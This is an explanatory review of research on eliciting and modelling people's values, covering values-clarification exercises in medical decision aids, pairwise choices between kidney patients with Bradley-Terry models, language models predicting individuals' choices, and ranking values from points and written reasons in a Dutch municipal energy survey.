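*Decisional conflict* fell by 0.20 standard deviations, based on 14 trials. This questionnaire measure, scored from 0 to 100, covers how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported people feel about a decision, and how unclear they are about what matters to them. In one recent trial the standard deviation was about 14 points, which would make the improvement roughly 3 points. Both effects are small, but the exercises are cheap and often take only a few minutes.

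Much of the evidence on congruence comes from *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?* (Witteman, Julien and colleagues, 2020), which tested eleven strategies in six studies. In the experiments that the meta-analysis uses, adults imagined that they had colon cancer and chose between two operations. Multicriteria decision analysis did the most to increase the share of choices that matched people's values. An exercise in which people spent a fixed budget of points on the attributes also increased it, but pros and cons and rating scales did not. All four types reduced decisional conflict where the researchers measured it, so it seems that an exercise can make people feel better about a decision without bringing it closer to their values.

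Decision analysis does not always help, however. It had no effect on congruence in a trial with 407 parents deciding about flu vaccination for their children. When the meta-analysis grouped the methods by whether they showed users what their values implied, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This result fits poorly with the obvious explanation of why decision analysis works, which is that people benefit from seeing which option fits their values. Trials that compared exercises directly do support this explanation, but there were only five.

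The result may also have a much less impressive explanation. Witteman and colleagues warn in the meta-analysis that the procedure of decision analysis resembles the outcome that researchers then measure. Suppose a patient moves the sliders more or less at random, ends up with 48, 32 and 20, sees B at the top of the screen and picks it. A researcher who compares her choice with those weights will count it as congruent. If she had stopped at 50, 30 and 20 and picked A, that choice would also have counted as congruent. Researchers therefore cannot use this measure to distinguish a patient who found out what she cares about from one who followed the display.

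Half of the trials involved people facing the decision in real life, but the main results depend heavily on fairly homogeneous groups making hypothetical choices. However, the researchers found no difference when they analysed real and hypothetical decisions separately. One of the real decisions was how to give birth after a caesarean. Among 742 pregnant women, those who used decision analysis had less decisional conflict and more often gave birth vaginally. The exercise evidently affected what happened to them, which most of the trials can't demonstrate, but the higher rate of vaginal births doesn't show whether more women got the birth that suited their values.

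### How researchers measure a values-congruent choice

A *values-congruent choice* is one that matches what the person said matters to them. Measuring it takes three steps, according to *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013): finding out the patient's goals or treatment preferences, recording the chosen option, and calculating how well the two agree. Of the 86 trials the paper covers, 13 reported some version of this, and the versions measured quite different things.

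Two trials counted how many patients received the treatment they had said they preferred. This is easy to check, but it leaves out the values behind the preference. If a woman asks for surgery and gets it, her case counts as a success even if surgery is a poor fit for everything she cares about.

Two other trials used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how well patients' ratings of their goals predicted their choices. This connects values with choices without requiring researchers to decide which option each value favours. But it mainly describes the group, and many individual patients can choose badly even when the average relationship is strong.

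Six trials used a composite score. They typically counted a choice as good if the patient knew the facts, felt clear about their values and had a definite intention. None of these conditions requires the intention to match the values. A man could understand prostate surgery, feel certain that avoiding incontinence matters most to him, firmly intend to have the operation most likely to cause it, and still be counted as making a good choice. Sepucha and colleagues point out that six of the eight studies behind an earlier Cochrane estimate of informed, values-based choice used this approach. That estimate may therefore largely restate the known findings that decision aids improve knowledge and reduce decisional conflict.

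Later trials were not much better. Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Improving?*, examined 49 of them and found that only 12 measured whether patients' choices matched their values. The trial reports cited no existing instrument for seven of the 12 measures and gave evidence of validity for only one.

Even with better instruments, a patient's stated values may be wrong. If a patient rates comfort at 10 and then chooses aggressive treatment, the choice may be a mistake, or the rating may be wrong and the choice may reflect what she really wants. She may also have a reason that wasn't on the list, such as a promise to her husband. All three cases look the same in the data. Some decisions may also leave little room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* describes a trial in which 94.2% of women who used an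 aid chose in line with their values, compared with 92.7% of those who did not use one.

*Are patient decision aids effective?* describes a dispute between two standards for judging decision aids: *coherence*, which asks whether a decision follows from the person's own values, and *correspondence*, which checks the results against objective external measures. The difference matters for screening. Crossnohere, Negash and colleagues (2025), in *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening*, found that decision tools roughly doubled the odds of being screened. A public health official might call that a success, but this result can't show whether the tools succeeded by the coherence standard, since some of the extra people screened may have had good reasons to decline.

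Sepucha and colleagues defend the coherence standard by comparing a medical decision to a bet, which we should judge by its odds and not its result. A patient who sensibly chooses surgery and then suffers a rare complication was unlucky but didn't decide badly. Judging decisions by health outcomes would also require a common scale, and patients disagree about how much discomfort an extra month of life is worth. This argument seems right for choices between reasonable options, which are the choices decision aids are meant for. But the standard makes the whole field depend on a measure that few trials have validated.

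### More congruence without more clarity

In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested whether trade-off questions work better than ranking. The 282 participants all had, or had previously had, another kind of cancer. They imagined having early-stage lung cancer, for which surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy offered about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group then ranked six attributes by importance, a second (the conjoint group) compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments on a nine-point scale, and a third did no exercise. The conjoint group also saw which attributes mattered most according to their answers, but not which treatment this favoured.

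Neither exercise made people feel clearer about their values or less conflicted, though the researchers had expected both to do so, and conjoint analysis to do so most. Average scores for feeling clear were 81 out of 100 after conjoint analysis, 85 after ranking and 82 with no exercise, differences small enough to be due to chance. But the conjoint group were significantly more likely than the other two groups to prefer the treatment that matched their most important attribute.

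One reading is that people can feel clear about their values without being clear about them. Scores were high even in the group with no exercise, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken being informed about the treatments for knowing what mattered to them. If so, people will say yes to a system that asks "Do you feel sure about your priorities?" even when their choices don't follow from those priorities.

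The congruence result is weaker than it looks. The researchers devised the measure after collecting the data, and it considered only one attribute per person. If someone ranked survival first, the researchers used the second-ranked attribute, because survival did not distinguish the treatments. More importantly, they identified the top attribute differently across groups, using conjoint answers in the conjoint group and a ranking in the other two. The higher congruence could therefore mean that conjoint analysis improved people's choices, or only that it predicts choices better than a ranking does. The second explanation is quite plausible, because in every pair the treatment on the left stood for radiotherapy and the one on the right for surgery, so comparing them was already very similar to choosing between the two real treatments.

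Exploratory results also suggest that the same exercise may not suit everyone. Among people who considered themselves bad with numbers, the conjoint group felt clearer and less conflicted than the group without an exercise. The reverse was true for people who considered themselves good with numbers.

### What a 2026 review adds

ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published a broader review in 2026, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, by Van Til, Peay and colleagues. It found 50 studies, up to April 2023, of exercises that express patients' preferences as numbers. Adaptive conjoint analysis was the most common method, used in 16 studies. Patients generally found the exercises useful and were willing to do them, though some misunderstood their purpose or complained that they were complex. The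 exercises took from under three minutes to over half an hour.

The reviewers conclude that no method has proved best. Only seven studies compared decisional conflict between patients who did an exercise and a control group, and three of those found that the exercise reduced it relative to educational material or a description of the options alone. The review also found too little evidence to confirm the earlier finding that congruence improves when patients see more personalized results, such as the name of their best-fitting treatment, though this does not show that such feedback is useless. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, and only two measured people's intended choice both before and after the exercise.

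Together with the 2021 results, this supports including an exercise of some kind in a decision aid, but it gives developers little reason to insist on a particular one. The case for showing patients a best match is the least certain, because the display can help a patient apply her values but can also push her towards an option that leads by only a tenth of a point.

Whichever exercise they used, nearly all the tools also limited patients to attributes that the developers had chosen. Patients could add an attribute of their own in only three of the 50 studies, and in two more they could pick from a prepared list. A woman who wants to be well enough for her sister's wedding in June can tell a typical aid that ease of recovery is very important. The aid will then favour the treatment with the easiest recovery, even if the hospital can only offer it in the week of the wedding. Later researchers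 have instead given language models a patient's values in plain text.

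## Learning moral priorities from choices between kidney patients

Conjoint analysis infers a patient's priorities from choices between imaginary treatments. Researchers who study moral judgment use the same approach, under the name *pairwise elicitation*, to learn how people would decide about somebody else's treatment. Their usual test case is the kidney transplant. Participants read short descriptions of two patients, choose which should get the only available kidney, and repeat this for dozens of other pairs. From these choices, a program works out how much weight each participant gives to features such as a patient's age or number of children.

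A patient who gets her own weights wrong in a decision aid bears the consequences herself, whereas weights for allocating kidneys would affect strangers.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is incompatible. A kidney exchange lets two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors. Algorithms decide who swaps with whom in countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Most exchanges give some matches more weight than others, and a committee often sets these weights ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to get the weights from members of the public instead.

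They started by asking 100 people online to name four features that an allocation policy should take into account and four that it should not. Age got 80 mentions in favour and 10 against. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, got 53 and 5, and general health got 44 and 9. The researchers kept these three and dropped everything less popular, including dependents (18 and 5) and criminal record (9 and 4). They concede that people answering an open question list only what comes to mind, and that the instructions used age as an example.

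Another 289 people then compared eight invented patients in all 28 possible pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The young, otherwise healthy light drinker won 94% of comparisons, and the old heavy drinker with cancer won 6%. Age was not the only factor, since the otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won more comparisons (56%) than the 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer (44%).

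The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, and uses the public's priorities only to choose between plans that reach it. Suppose two patients have blood type B and donors of type A, and only one patient has type A and a donor of type B. Only one of the type B patients can be matched, and the algorithm uses the priorities to choose which. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients, whatever their profile. The adapted one matched about as many overall, but matched patients with the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as those with the least favoured. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

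Freedman and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, where patients, donors and surgeons would need a say.

### How the model turns choices into weights

The team analysed the answers with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each patient profile a score. The probability that people choose one profile over another is its score divided by the sum of both scores. The top profile scored 1 and the runner-up 0.24, so under the model people would choose the top one about 81% of the time. The scores only describe how often people choose one patient over another, not how much more important it is to save that patient. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the kidney matches barely changed.

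Later studies estimate a weight for each feature instead of a score for each patient, so that the model can also score patients nobody has compared. The formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_F w_F\,(A_F - B_F)$$

where $P(A)$ is the chance that the person chooses patient A, $A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' figures for feature $F$, and $w_F$ is the weight of that feature. The left side is the *log odds* of choosing A. It is zero when both choices are equally likely and positive when A is the favourite. The program looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. This is the formula from the nurse's two jobs, except that $U$ is now a weighted sum of features and the weights have absorbed $\beta$.

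Suppose a participant's weights are 0.1 for each year of life that a transplant would add and 0.5 for each dependent. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B but has two fewer dependents. The log odds are

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0$$

so the ten years exactly offset the two dependents, and the model expects her to choose A half the time. The table keeps the ten-year advantage and varies the number of dependents. The last column shows how often she would contradict herself if she answered the same question twice, which is $2P(A)P(B)$.

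| A's dependents compared with B's | Log odds | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fewer | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| One fewer | 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| The same | 1 | 73% | 39% |
| Two more | 2 | 88% | 21% |
| Four more | 3 | 95% | 9% |

Contradictions are most common when the two patients score equally and become rarer as the gap between their scores grows. They also depend on the size of the weights. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1 would still trade five years for one dependent, but with equal numbers of dependents she would choose A 88% of the time instead of 73%. The weights therefore combine how a person ranks the considerations with how consistently she applies that ranking.

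A system that picks the patient with the higher score hides all of this. If the program estimated 0.11 for a year of life instead of 0.1, patient A would lead by 0.1 in the tied case. The model would then predict that the participant would choose A about 52% of the time, but the system would choose A every time.

### How often people change their answers

In surveys of moral priorities, each person nearly always answers each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They measured *response stability*, the share of times that a person gives their usual answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks the same patient in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable. The minimum is 50%, which means the person picked each patient equally often.

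The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that were repeated in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make them harder to recognise. When nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. They did so 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs, and 90% of the time for the one truly controversial pair in the smaller study, which had 19 people. People therefore departed from their usual answer to a controversial pair roughly 10 to 15% of the time (the paper's abstract says 10 to 18%). Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated comparison.

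The best predictor of whether participants changed their answers was how close the two patients' scores were under the participant's own weights, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. The number of features on which the patients differed does not explain the changes. One pair differed on all five features and still had 99% stability, because four of the five favoured the same patient. Carelessness does not explain the changes well either, since on all three controversial pairs people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1.

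This is a problem for anyone designing the questions because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls reveal the most about how a person decides. If patient A is better on every feature, choosing A doesn't show how many years of life the person considers worth one dependent. Only close pairs can establish that rate, and people's answers to those are the least reliable.

The team also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed about new pairs of patients about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of different people. This comparison somewhat understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while those of the same person learned from only one session each. When the researchers simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions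 still agreed only 89% of the time. About half of the 20% disagreement between models of the same person is therefore probably due to having so few answers to learn from.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a bigger version with eight features per patient. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and they did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other. The study also gives better evidence that close calls cause the changes, because it found the same pattern as Boerstler's team while estimating people's weights only from questions that were not repeated. Boerstler's team had estimated the weights partly from the repeated questions.

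They then tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. The error rate was higher for people who were unstable both in their answers and in the models fitted to each session than for people who were stable in both. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-2, an old language model, trained on everyone's answers together, to 16 points for a neural network trained on one person's answers. However, GPT-2 made more errors than the neural network for every group. Part of the gap is inevitable, since no model can reliably predict someone who contradicts herself. But for the unstable group, the predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed after training, which random slips alone would not cause.

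### When people's accounts differ from their choices

Participants who finished all five sessions also reported how much each feature had influenced them. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with the importance of each feature in the fitted models. Surprisingly, the importance scores matched least well for the people with the most stable answers. They based their decisions mainly on a few features but said that more mattered. The difference between groups was borderline statistically significant, and the groups did not clearly differ when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in their own words.

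Some of these people may sincerely say that a factor such as waiting time matters but rarely let it decide a choice. But a participant's account could also be right and the model misleading. Suppose she compares years of life first and considers waiting time only to break ties. Ties are rare in randomly generated pairs, so the model would learn a weight close to zero for waiting time, even though it is part of her rule.

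The weighted sum also describes some people's reasoning poorly. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite interviews in which many participants described rules with cut-off points, like that of the patient who rules out any treatment with a slow recovery. A sum with fixed weights also gives the step from 20 to 25 extra years of life the same value as the step from 0 to 5. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), which reanalyses the data from Boerstler's team, includes a decision process in which each further year counts for less than the one before.

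Other priorities cannot show up in a single comparison. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of wanting harm not to fall disproportionately on protected groups. For kidneys, someone might want poor patients to get a fair share of transplants over the year. Whether the poorer of two patients should get this kidney then depends on who got the others. The participant has to choose without that information, and the program treats her choice as a judgment about these two people. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from a person's answers, however many comparisons she makes.

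### What a changed answer means

If people change their answers because they are tired or distracted, the changes are noise, and a person's usual answer is the best evidence of what she thinks. A model based on hundreds of her choices may then represent her views better than any single session does. If a doctor trained such a model while rested, a hospital could reasonably prefer it to her own judgment at four in the morning.

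A changed answer may also be a real change of mind. Few people have a settled view on how many years of life outweigh two dependents, and they may form one while answering. In the study of 404 people, the most stable participants relied more and more on their most important feature over the sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been working out what they thought or saving effort. A system should follow their later answers in the first case and their earlier answers in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Real change was probably slow on average. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), and the whole study lasted little more than a week for most people.

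The philosopher Ruth Chang offers a different explanation in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options *on a par*. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If the participant judged the two kidney patients exactly equal, one more year of life for patient A should lead her to favor A. If the patients are on a par, the participant may still be unable to say that A has the better claim. Her answers could then differ from day to day even if she paid attention and her views stayed the same.

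The Bradley-Terry model hides this, as any single score would. Flanigan and Si keep the considerations for each side separate. In the tied case, patient A's extra years count 1 in A's favour and patient B's extra dependents count 1 in B's favour. The total is 2 and the difference is 0, which they classify as *conflict*. If the two patients are almost identical, with 0.1 in favour of each, the difference is still 0 but the total is only 0.2, which they classify as *indifference*. Bradley-Terry predicts a 50% chance of choosing either patient in both cases, though a person might find the first choice very hard and have no strong feelings about the second. Conflict in this sense describes a difficulty similar to parity, but not quite the same.

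This is a strong reason to let people answer "undecided". Forced answers detect parity poorly. With these weights, an extra year would raise the chance of choosing A from 50% to only about 52%, which is hard to distinguish from noise even after many repetitions. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, allowing undecided answers also considerably reduced the number of questions needed, because each undecided answer shows that a pair is close to a tie. However, the simulated participants reported their indecision as the model assumed, while real people might also choose "undecided" to avoid an unpleasant question.

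If two patients really are on a par for the person whose values a system follows, more data will not reveal a preference between them. The system could return the choice to that person or draw lots. It should not use a lead of 0.1 to settle every such case in the same direction, because the exchange simulations showed that consistent tie-breaking adds up over thousands of patients. It also does not follow that either choice is fine, since, as Boerstler and colleagues remark, the patients are not indifferent even if the decision-maker is.

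The studies do not show which explanation is right, and different people probably change their answers for different reasons. Inattention alone is a poor explanation for the longer response times and the concentration near ties, but both are compatible with parity and with people still making up their minds. Repeating a question within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, could help to distinguish parity from people still making up their minds, since few people revise their moral views within 20 minutes.

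### Giving the choices to a language model

A Bradley-Terry model can use only the features its designers chose, while a language model can process any description of a patient. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples of a person's past choices are enough for a language model to predict that person's other choices. They used the answers of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. Eight language models were given 20 of a person's choices and predicted the other 20.

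The examples did not reliably help the language models. Four became more accurate and four became less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, for instance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. The researchers also trained two simple conventional models on the same 20 choices, which reached 77% and 82%. The choices therefore contained enough information about the person's priorities to make more accurate predictions possible, but the language models did not use it.

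All eight language models date from 2024 or 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the newest, gained the most, so current models may well do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a system has learned someone's priorities just because it was given examples of her decisions. A developer can easily test this by holding back some of her choices and checking whether the system predicts them better with the examples than without them.

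The same paper found that language models hardly ever used an option to toss a coin between the patients, whereas people used it on almost every question. Training on 3,960 human decisions partly helped with both problems. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% when it had to choose a patient. When tossing a coin was also an option, the trained models started to use it, but more than 60% of their coin tosses were on questions where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases in which the person was undecided, so a system like this would often ask for help with decisions its user finds easy and make hard ones alone.

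### Letting users correct the model

Accurate predictions may not be enough for people who let a system decide for them. In their 2026 position paper, Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should also be able to build systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information, and that report this reasoning truthfully. They asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first could not explain its decisions. The second and third explained theirs accurately, but the second's reasoning could feel foreign, while the third's mirrored that of "a thoughtful, informed person".

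A clear majority preferred the human-like system in five of 16 areas, including medical allocation and advice on moral dilemmas. For kidney allocation and self-driving cars, over a quarter of participants called it essential that the system decide as they would if they had enough time and information, and roughly another quarter called this very desirable. More than half rated being able to adjust the system's reasoning as essential or very desirable. When participants ranked different versions, their favourite was a human-like system that was easy to understand and open to correction.

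The wording probably helped the human-like option, since few people would turn down a thoughtful, informed adviser for a foreign one. A thoughtful person may also reason quite differently from the user. The survey asked what people would like but didn't test whether such a system leads to decisions they would later endorse. Critics of the proposal say trust should depend on performance, whatever the reasoning behind it. The paper's reply is that many users do care most about accuracy, but that some will not hand over serious decisions to a system whose reasoning they do not share.

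Another objection is that modelling one person's reasoning takes too much data. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and using people's explanations to reduce the number of choices needed. They propose a program that learns a readable model from pairwise choices and then shows it to the user, who can try it on new cases and edit its rules. For the participant with weights of 0.1 and 0.5, it might display "five years of life count as much as one dependent". She may accept this, or say that dependents should matter only if they are young children. In the second case, changing the weights would not have fixed the model, because it did not record the dependents' ages.

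Sometimes the user's correction will contradict her choices. The paper's example is a hiring manager who says he values educational diversity but consistently picks graduates of elite universities. A system that follows his choices would reproduce a habit he may want to break, but the principle he states may be one he gives up whenever it requires a sacrifice. Keswani and colleagues would have the system show him the conflict and ask whether to change the model or the decision. That seems right, although they acknowledge there is little evidence on how best to do it. A user who sees an unflattering summary of his choices may correct it to fit the way he would like to see himself, so the system should probably show him which past decisions his correction would have changed. It could also ask for reasons at the time of each choice, as researchers did in a Dutch survey on energy policy.

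## Reading values from written reasons in a Dutch energy survey

In April 2020, Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands, began surveying its residents on what they considered important for future energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six policies and could then write a reason for each policy they had given points to. *When digital mass participation meets citizen deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) reports that 1,376 people took part, about 2% of the inhabitants. A citizen forum turned the results into recommendations, which the municipal council approved unanimously.

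Researchers at Delft University of Technology used the survey to estimate how each participant ranks five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (somebody clearly taking charge), cooperation, and self-determination (residents making their own decisions about energy). Their main account is *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 3,229 written reasons from 876 participants. The last column of the table shows which value came up most often in the reasons for each policy.

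| Policy | Average points | Most frequent value in the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 29 | Leadership |
| Residents do it themselves | 22 | Self-determination |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 15 | Nature and landscape |
| Energy storage for the whole country | 13 | Cost-effectiveness |
| The market decides | 9 | Cost-effectiveness |
| Becoming a major energy supplier | 5 | Cost-effectiveness |

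### Why the points are not enough

A resident who gives most of her points to letting the market decide may want low costs and expect competition to deliver them. Or she may care most about the landscape and believe, perhaps wrongly, that private companies would build very few wind turbines in Friesland. In either case, her points reflect both a value and a factual belief that could be wrong, and researchers cannot separate the two from the points alone.

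Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$, which says how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The observed behaviour $\pi$ is then

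$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the resident's behaviour $\pi$ and has to infer both her planner $p$ and her reward function $R$. Any $R$ is compatible with that behaviour, because $p$ could be a planner that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$. So even someone who knew how the resident would act in every possible situation could not deduce what she wants. Whatever a system does on her behalf, there is some $R$ consistent with her behaviour for which the system's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

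Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any. The person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or she wants at every moment to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, or she wants to avoid exactly what she does and always fails. Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation would also have to describe her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Worse, every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants.

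Programs that learn from choices get around this by assuming something about $p$. For instance, the models of pairwise choices between kidney patients assume that people choose what they consider better but make random errors. But a false belief about what the market would do is not a random error, because the resident would repeat it in every question about the market. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about $p$ that observation alone cannot supply *normative assumptions*. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

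One of their examples suggests where reasons might help. A poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls either way, but anyone who could see whether her decision depended on her cards or on his manner could tell which goal she had. A written reason gives a rough view of what a decision depended on. If the resident writes that companies will keep turbines away from the lakes, the council learns both what she values and what she believes, and can check the belief.

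But writing a sentence is also behaviour, so the proof applies to it too. A person's written reasons narrow down what she wants only if one assumes that those reasons are related to her values in some regular way. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

### Scheffler's premise

The Delft group takes its assumption from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's essay on valuing, the first in the collection *Equality and Tradition*. Scheffler holds that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that someone who values a thing is disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action when they are relevant. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a woman who values online privacy. She may still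 post a photo of her conference talk because recognition matters more to her then. But if privacy never affects her deliberations, she probably does not value it.

From this the group infers that if a resident's values influenced how she divided her points, they should appear in her reasons, and that her reasons should take precedence where they conflict with her points. This goes further than Scheffler's claim, which concerns what people take into account when they deliberate. A line typed into a survey box may leave out much of that. Someone can weigh the cost carefully and not mention it because it seems too obvious.

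### Finding the values with Axies

A system cannot rank a person's values without a list of candidates. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues present Axies (Greek for "values"), a procedure in which people and language software together find the values relevant to one context. They suspect that laypeople find it easier to choose between context-specific values, such as landscape preservation and energy independence, than between general ones, such as security and self-direction, and that policymakers learn more from the context-specific choice.

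In the first phase, *exploration*, three annotators work separately. Each reads one written opinion at a time and records any value behind it, with a name and some keywords. The software represents the meaning of each opinion as a list of 768 numbers. It uses these numbers to choose each annotator's next opinion, picking the one that differs most from everything the group has already read and from the values that annotator has already recorded. This shows the annotators a wide range of views without their having to read the whole collection. They stop when new opinions no longer change their lists of values. With the energy survey, this took a little over an hour and produced about 13 values per annotator.

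In the second phase, *consolidation*, the three meet. The software shows them the two most similar values on their combined lists, and they decide whether to merge them, reword them or leave them unchanged before moving on to the next pair. At the end they write a sentence for each value saying what holding it means. This took about two hours.

Two groups of three went through the whole procedure and arrived at 14 and 13 values. Some values matched under different names, such as one group's "planning for rainy days" and the other's "technical reliability". When crowd workers applied both lists to the same 100 opinions, every value on one list overlapped with at least one on the other. This test is easy to pass, since a single shared opinion counts as an overlap, but the lists do seem to contain similar values.

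The researchers also compared the lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two policy experts rated the energy values much more useful for energy policy. Crowd workers found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's but used them more often when labelling opinions. They also agreed more about where the energy values applied, though agreement was low for every list.

### Labelling the reasons

The ranking study took its values from an earlier manual annotation of the survey, not from an Axies list. Four annotators had identified 18 values and labelled each reason with the values it expressed. Liscio, Siebert and their co-authors kept the five values with at least 250 mentions. Some of these were mentioned mostly in reasons for one policy. Of 458 mentions of leadership, for example, 349 were in reasons for letting the municipality take the lead.

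Labels like these depend heavily on the reader. In *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five computer science students labeled 50 reasons from the same survey, using 20 value categories adapted from Schwartz's theory. Their agreement was 0.01 for values and 0.51 for the topic of each reason, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The low agreement on values was probably due in part to the general list, which supports using lists made for the context.

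The researchers then had a small language model predict each student's value labels. When the model was given ten examples of how that student had marked sentiment, emotion, arguments and topics, its average F1 score rose from 0.22 to about 0.35. F1 penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. This suggests that value labels depend partly on who assigns them, so a system that infers values from a resident's written reasons should let the resident correct its inferences.

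### From points and reasons to a ranking

To rank values from points, the program needs to know which values each policy serves. The researchers built a table with a 1 wherever at least 20 reasons for a policy mentioned a value, and a 0 elsewhere. A value's score for a participant is the total number of points she gave to policies with a 1 for that value:

$$U_v = \sum_o VO_{v,o}\, c_o$$

where $c_o$ is the number of points for policy $o$ and $VO_{v,o}$ is the entry for value $v$ and policy $o$.

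A hypothetical resident gives 40 points to the municipality taking the lead, 40 to generation in a few places and 20 to the market. Based on her points alone, cost-effectiveness ranks first among her values, because it has a 1 for all three policies. But the reasons she writes are about landscape. She says that the municipality can stop turbines from spreading everywhere, and that a few large sites would keep the rest of the countryside open. She gives no reason for her points to the market.

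The most influential of the group's rules compares each reason with the ranking from points. If a reason mentions one value but omits a higher-ranked one, the program changes the higher-ranked value's entry for that policy to 0, for this participant only. Here the entries for cost-effectiveness become 0 for the first two policies.

| Value | Municipality leads | A few large sites | Market decides | Score from points | Score after reasons |
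|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 40, then 0 | 40, then 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Nature and landscape | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Leadership | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Landscape moves to first place, which seems right. But cost-effectiveness falls from first to last, below three values that she also did not mention. Those three keep their scores only because they already ranked below landscape. A resident who leaves out cost because she takes it for granted that public money should be well spent gets the same ranking as one who would pay almost anything to protect the view.

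The group tested two other rules. One uses reasons only to break ties. The other detects conflicts between a participant's reasons for different policies. If she mentions leadership for the municipal policy and self-determination for the residents' policy, the program stops counting leadership towards the residents' policy and self-determination towards the municipal policy. The combined method applies this rule first, then the one in the earlier example, then the tie-breaker.

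### How the rankings compared with human judgement

Two people who knew the survey read participants' points and reasons, and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They answered "I do not know" in more than a quarter of 1,047 judgments. Both gave an answer on the same pair of values in 269 cases, and they agreed in only 122. On those 122, Liscio and colleagues found that the combined method matched the judges 2.64 times as often as points alone. The 2022 version of the study, which used a slightly different table of values and policies, reported a ratio of 3.31. Counting how often a participant's reasons mentioned each value did almost as well as the combined method, so the points added little.

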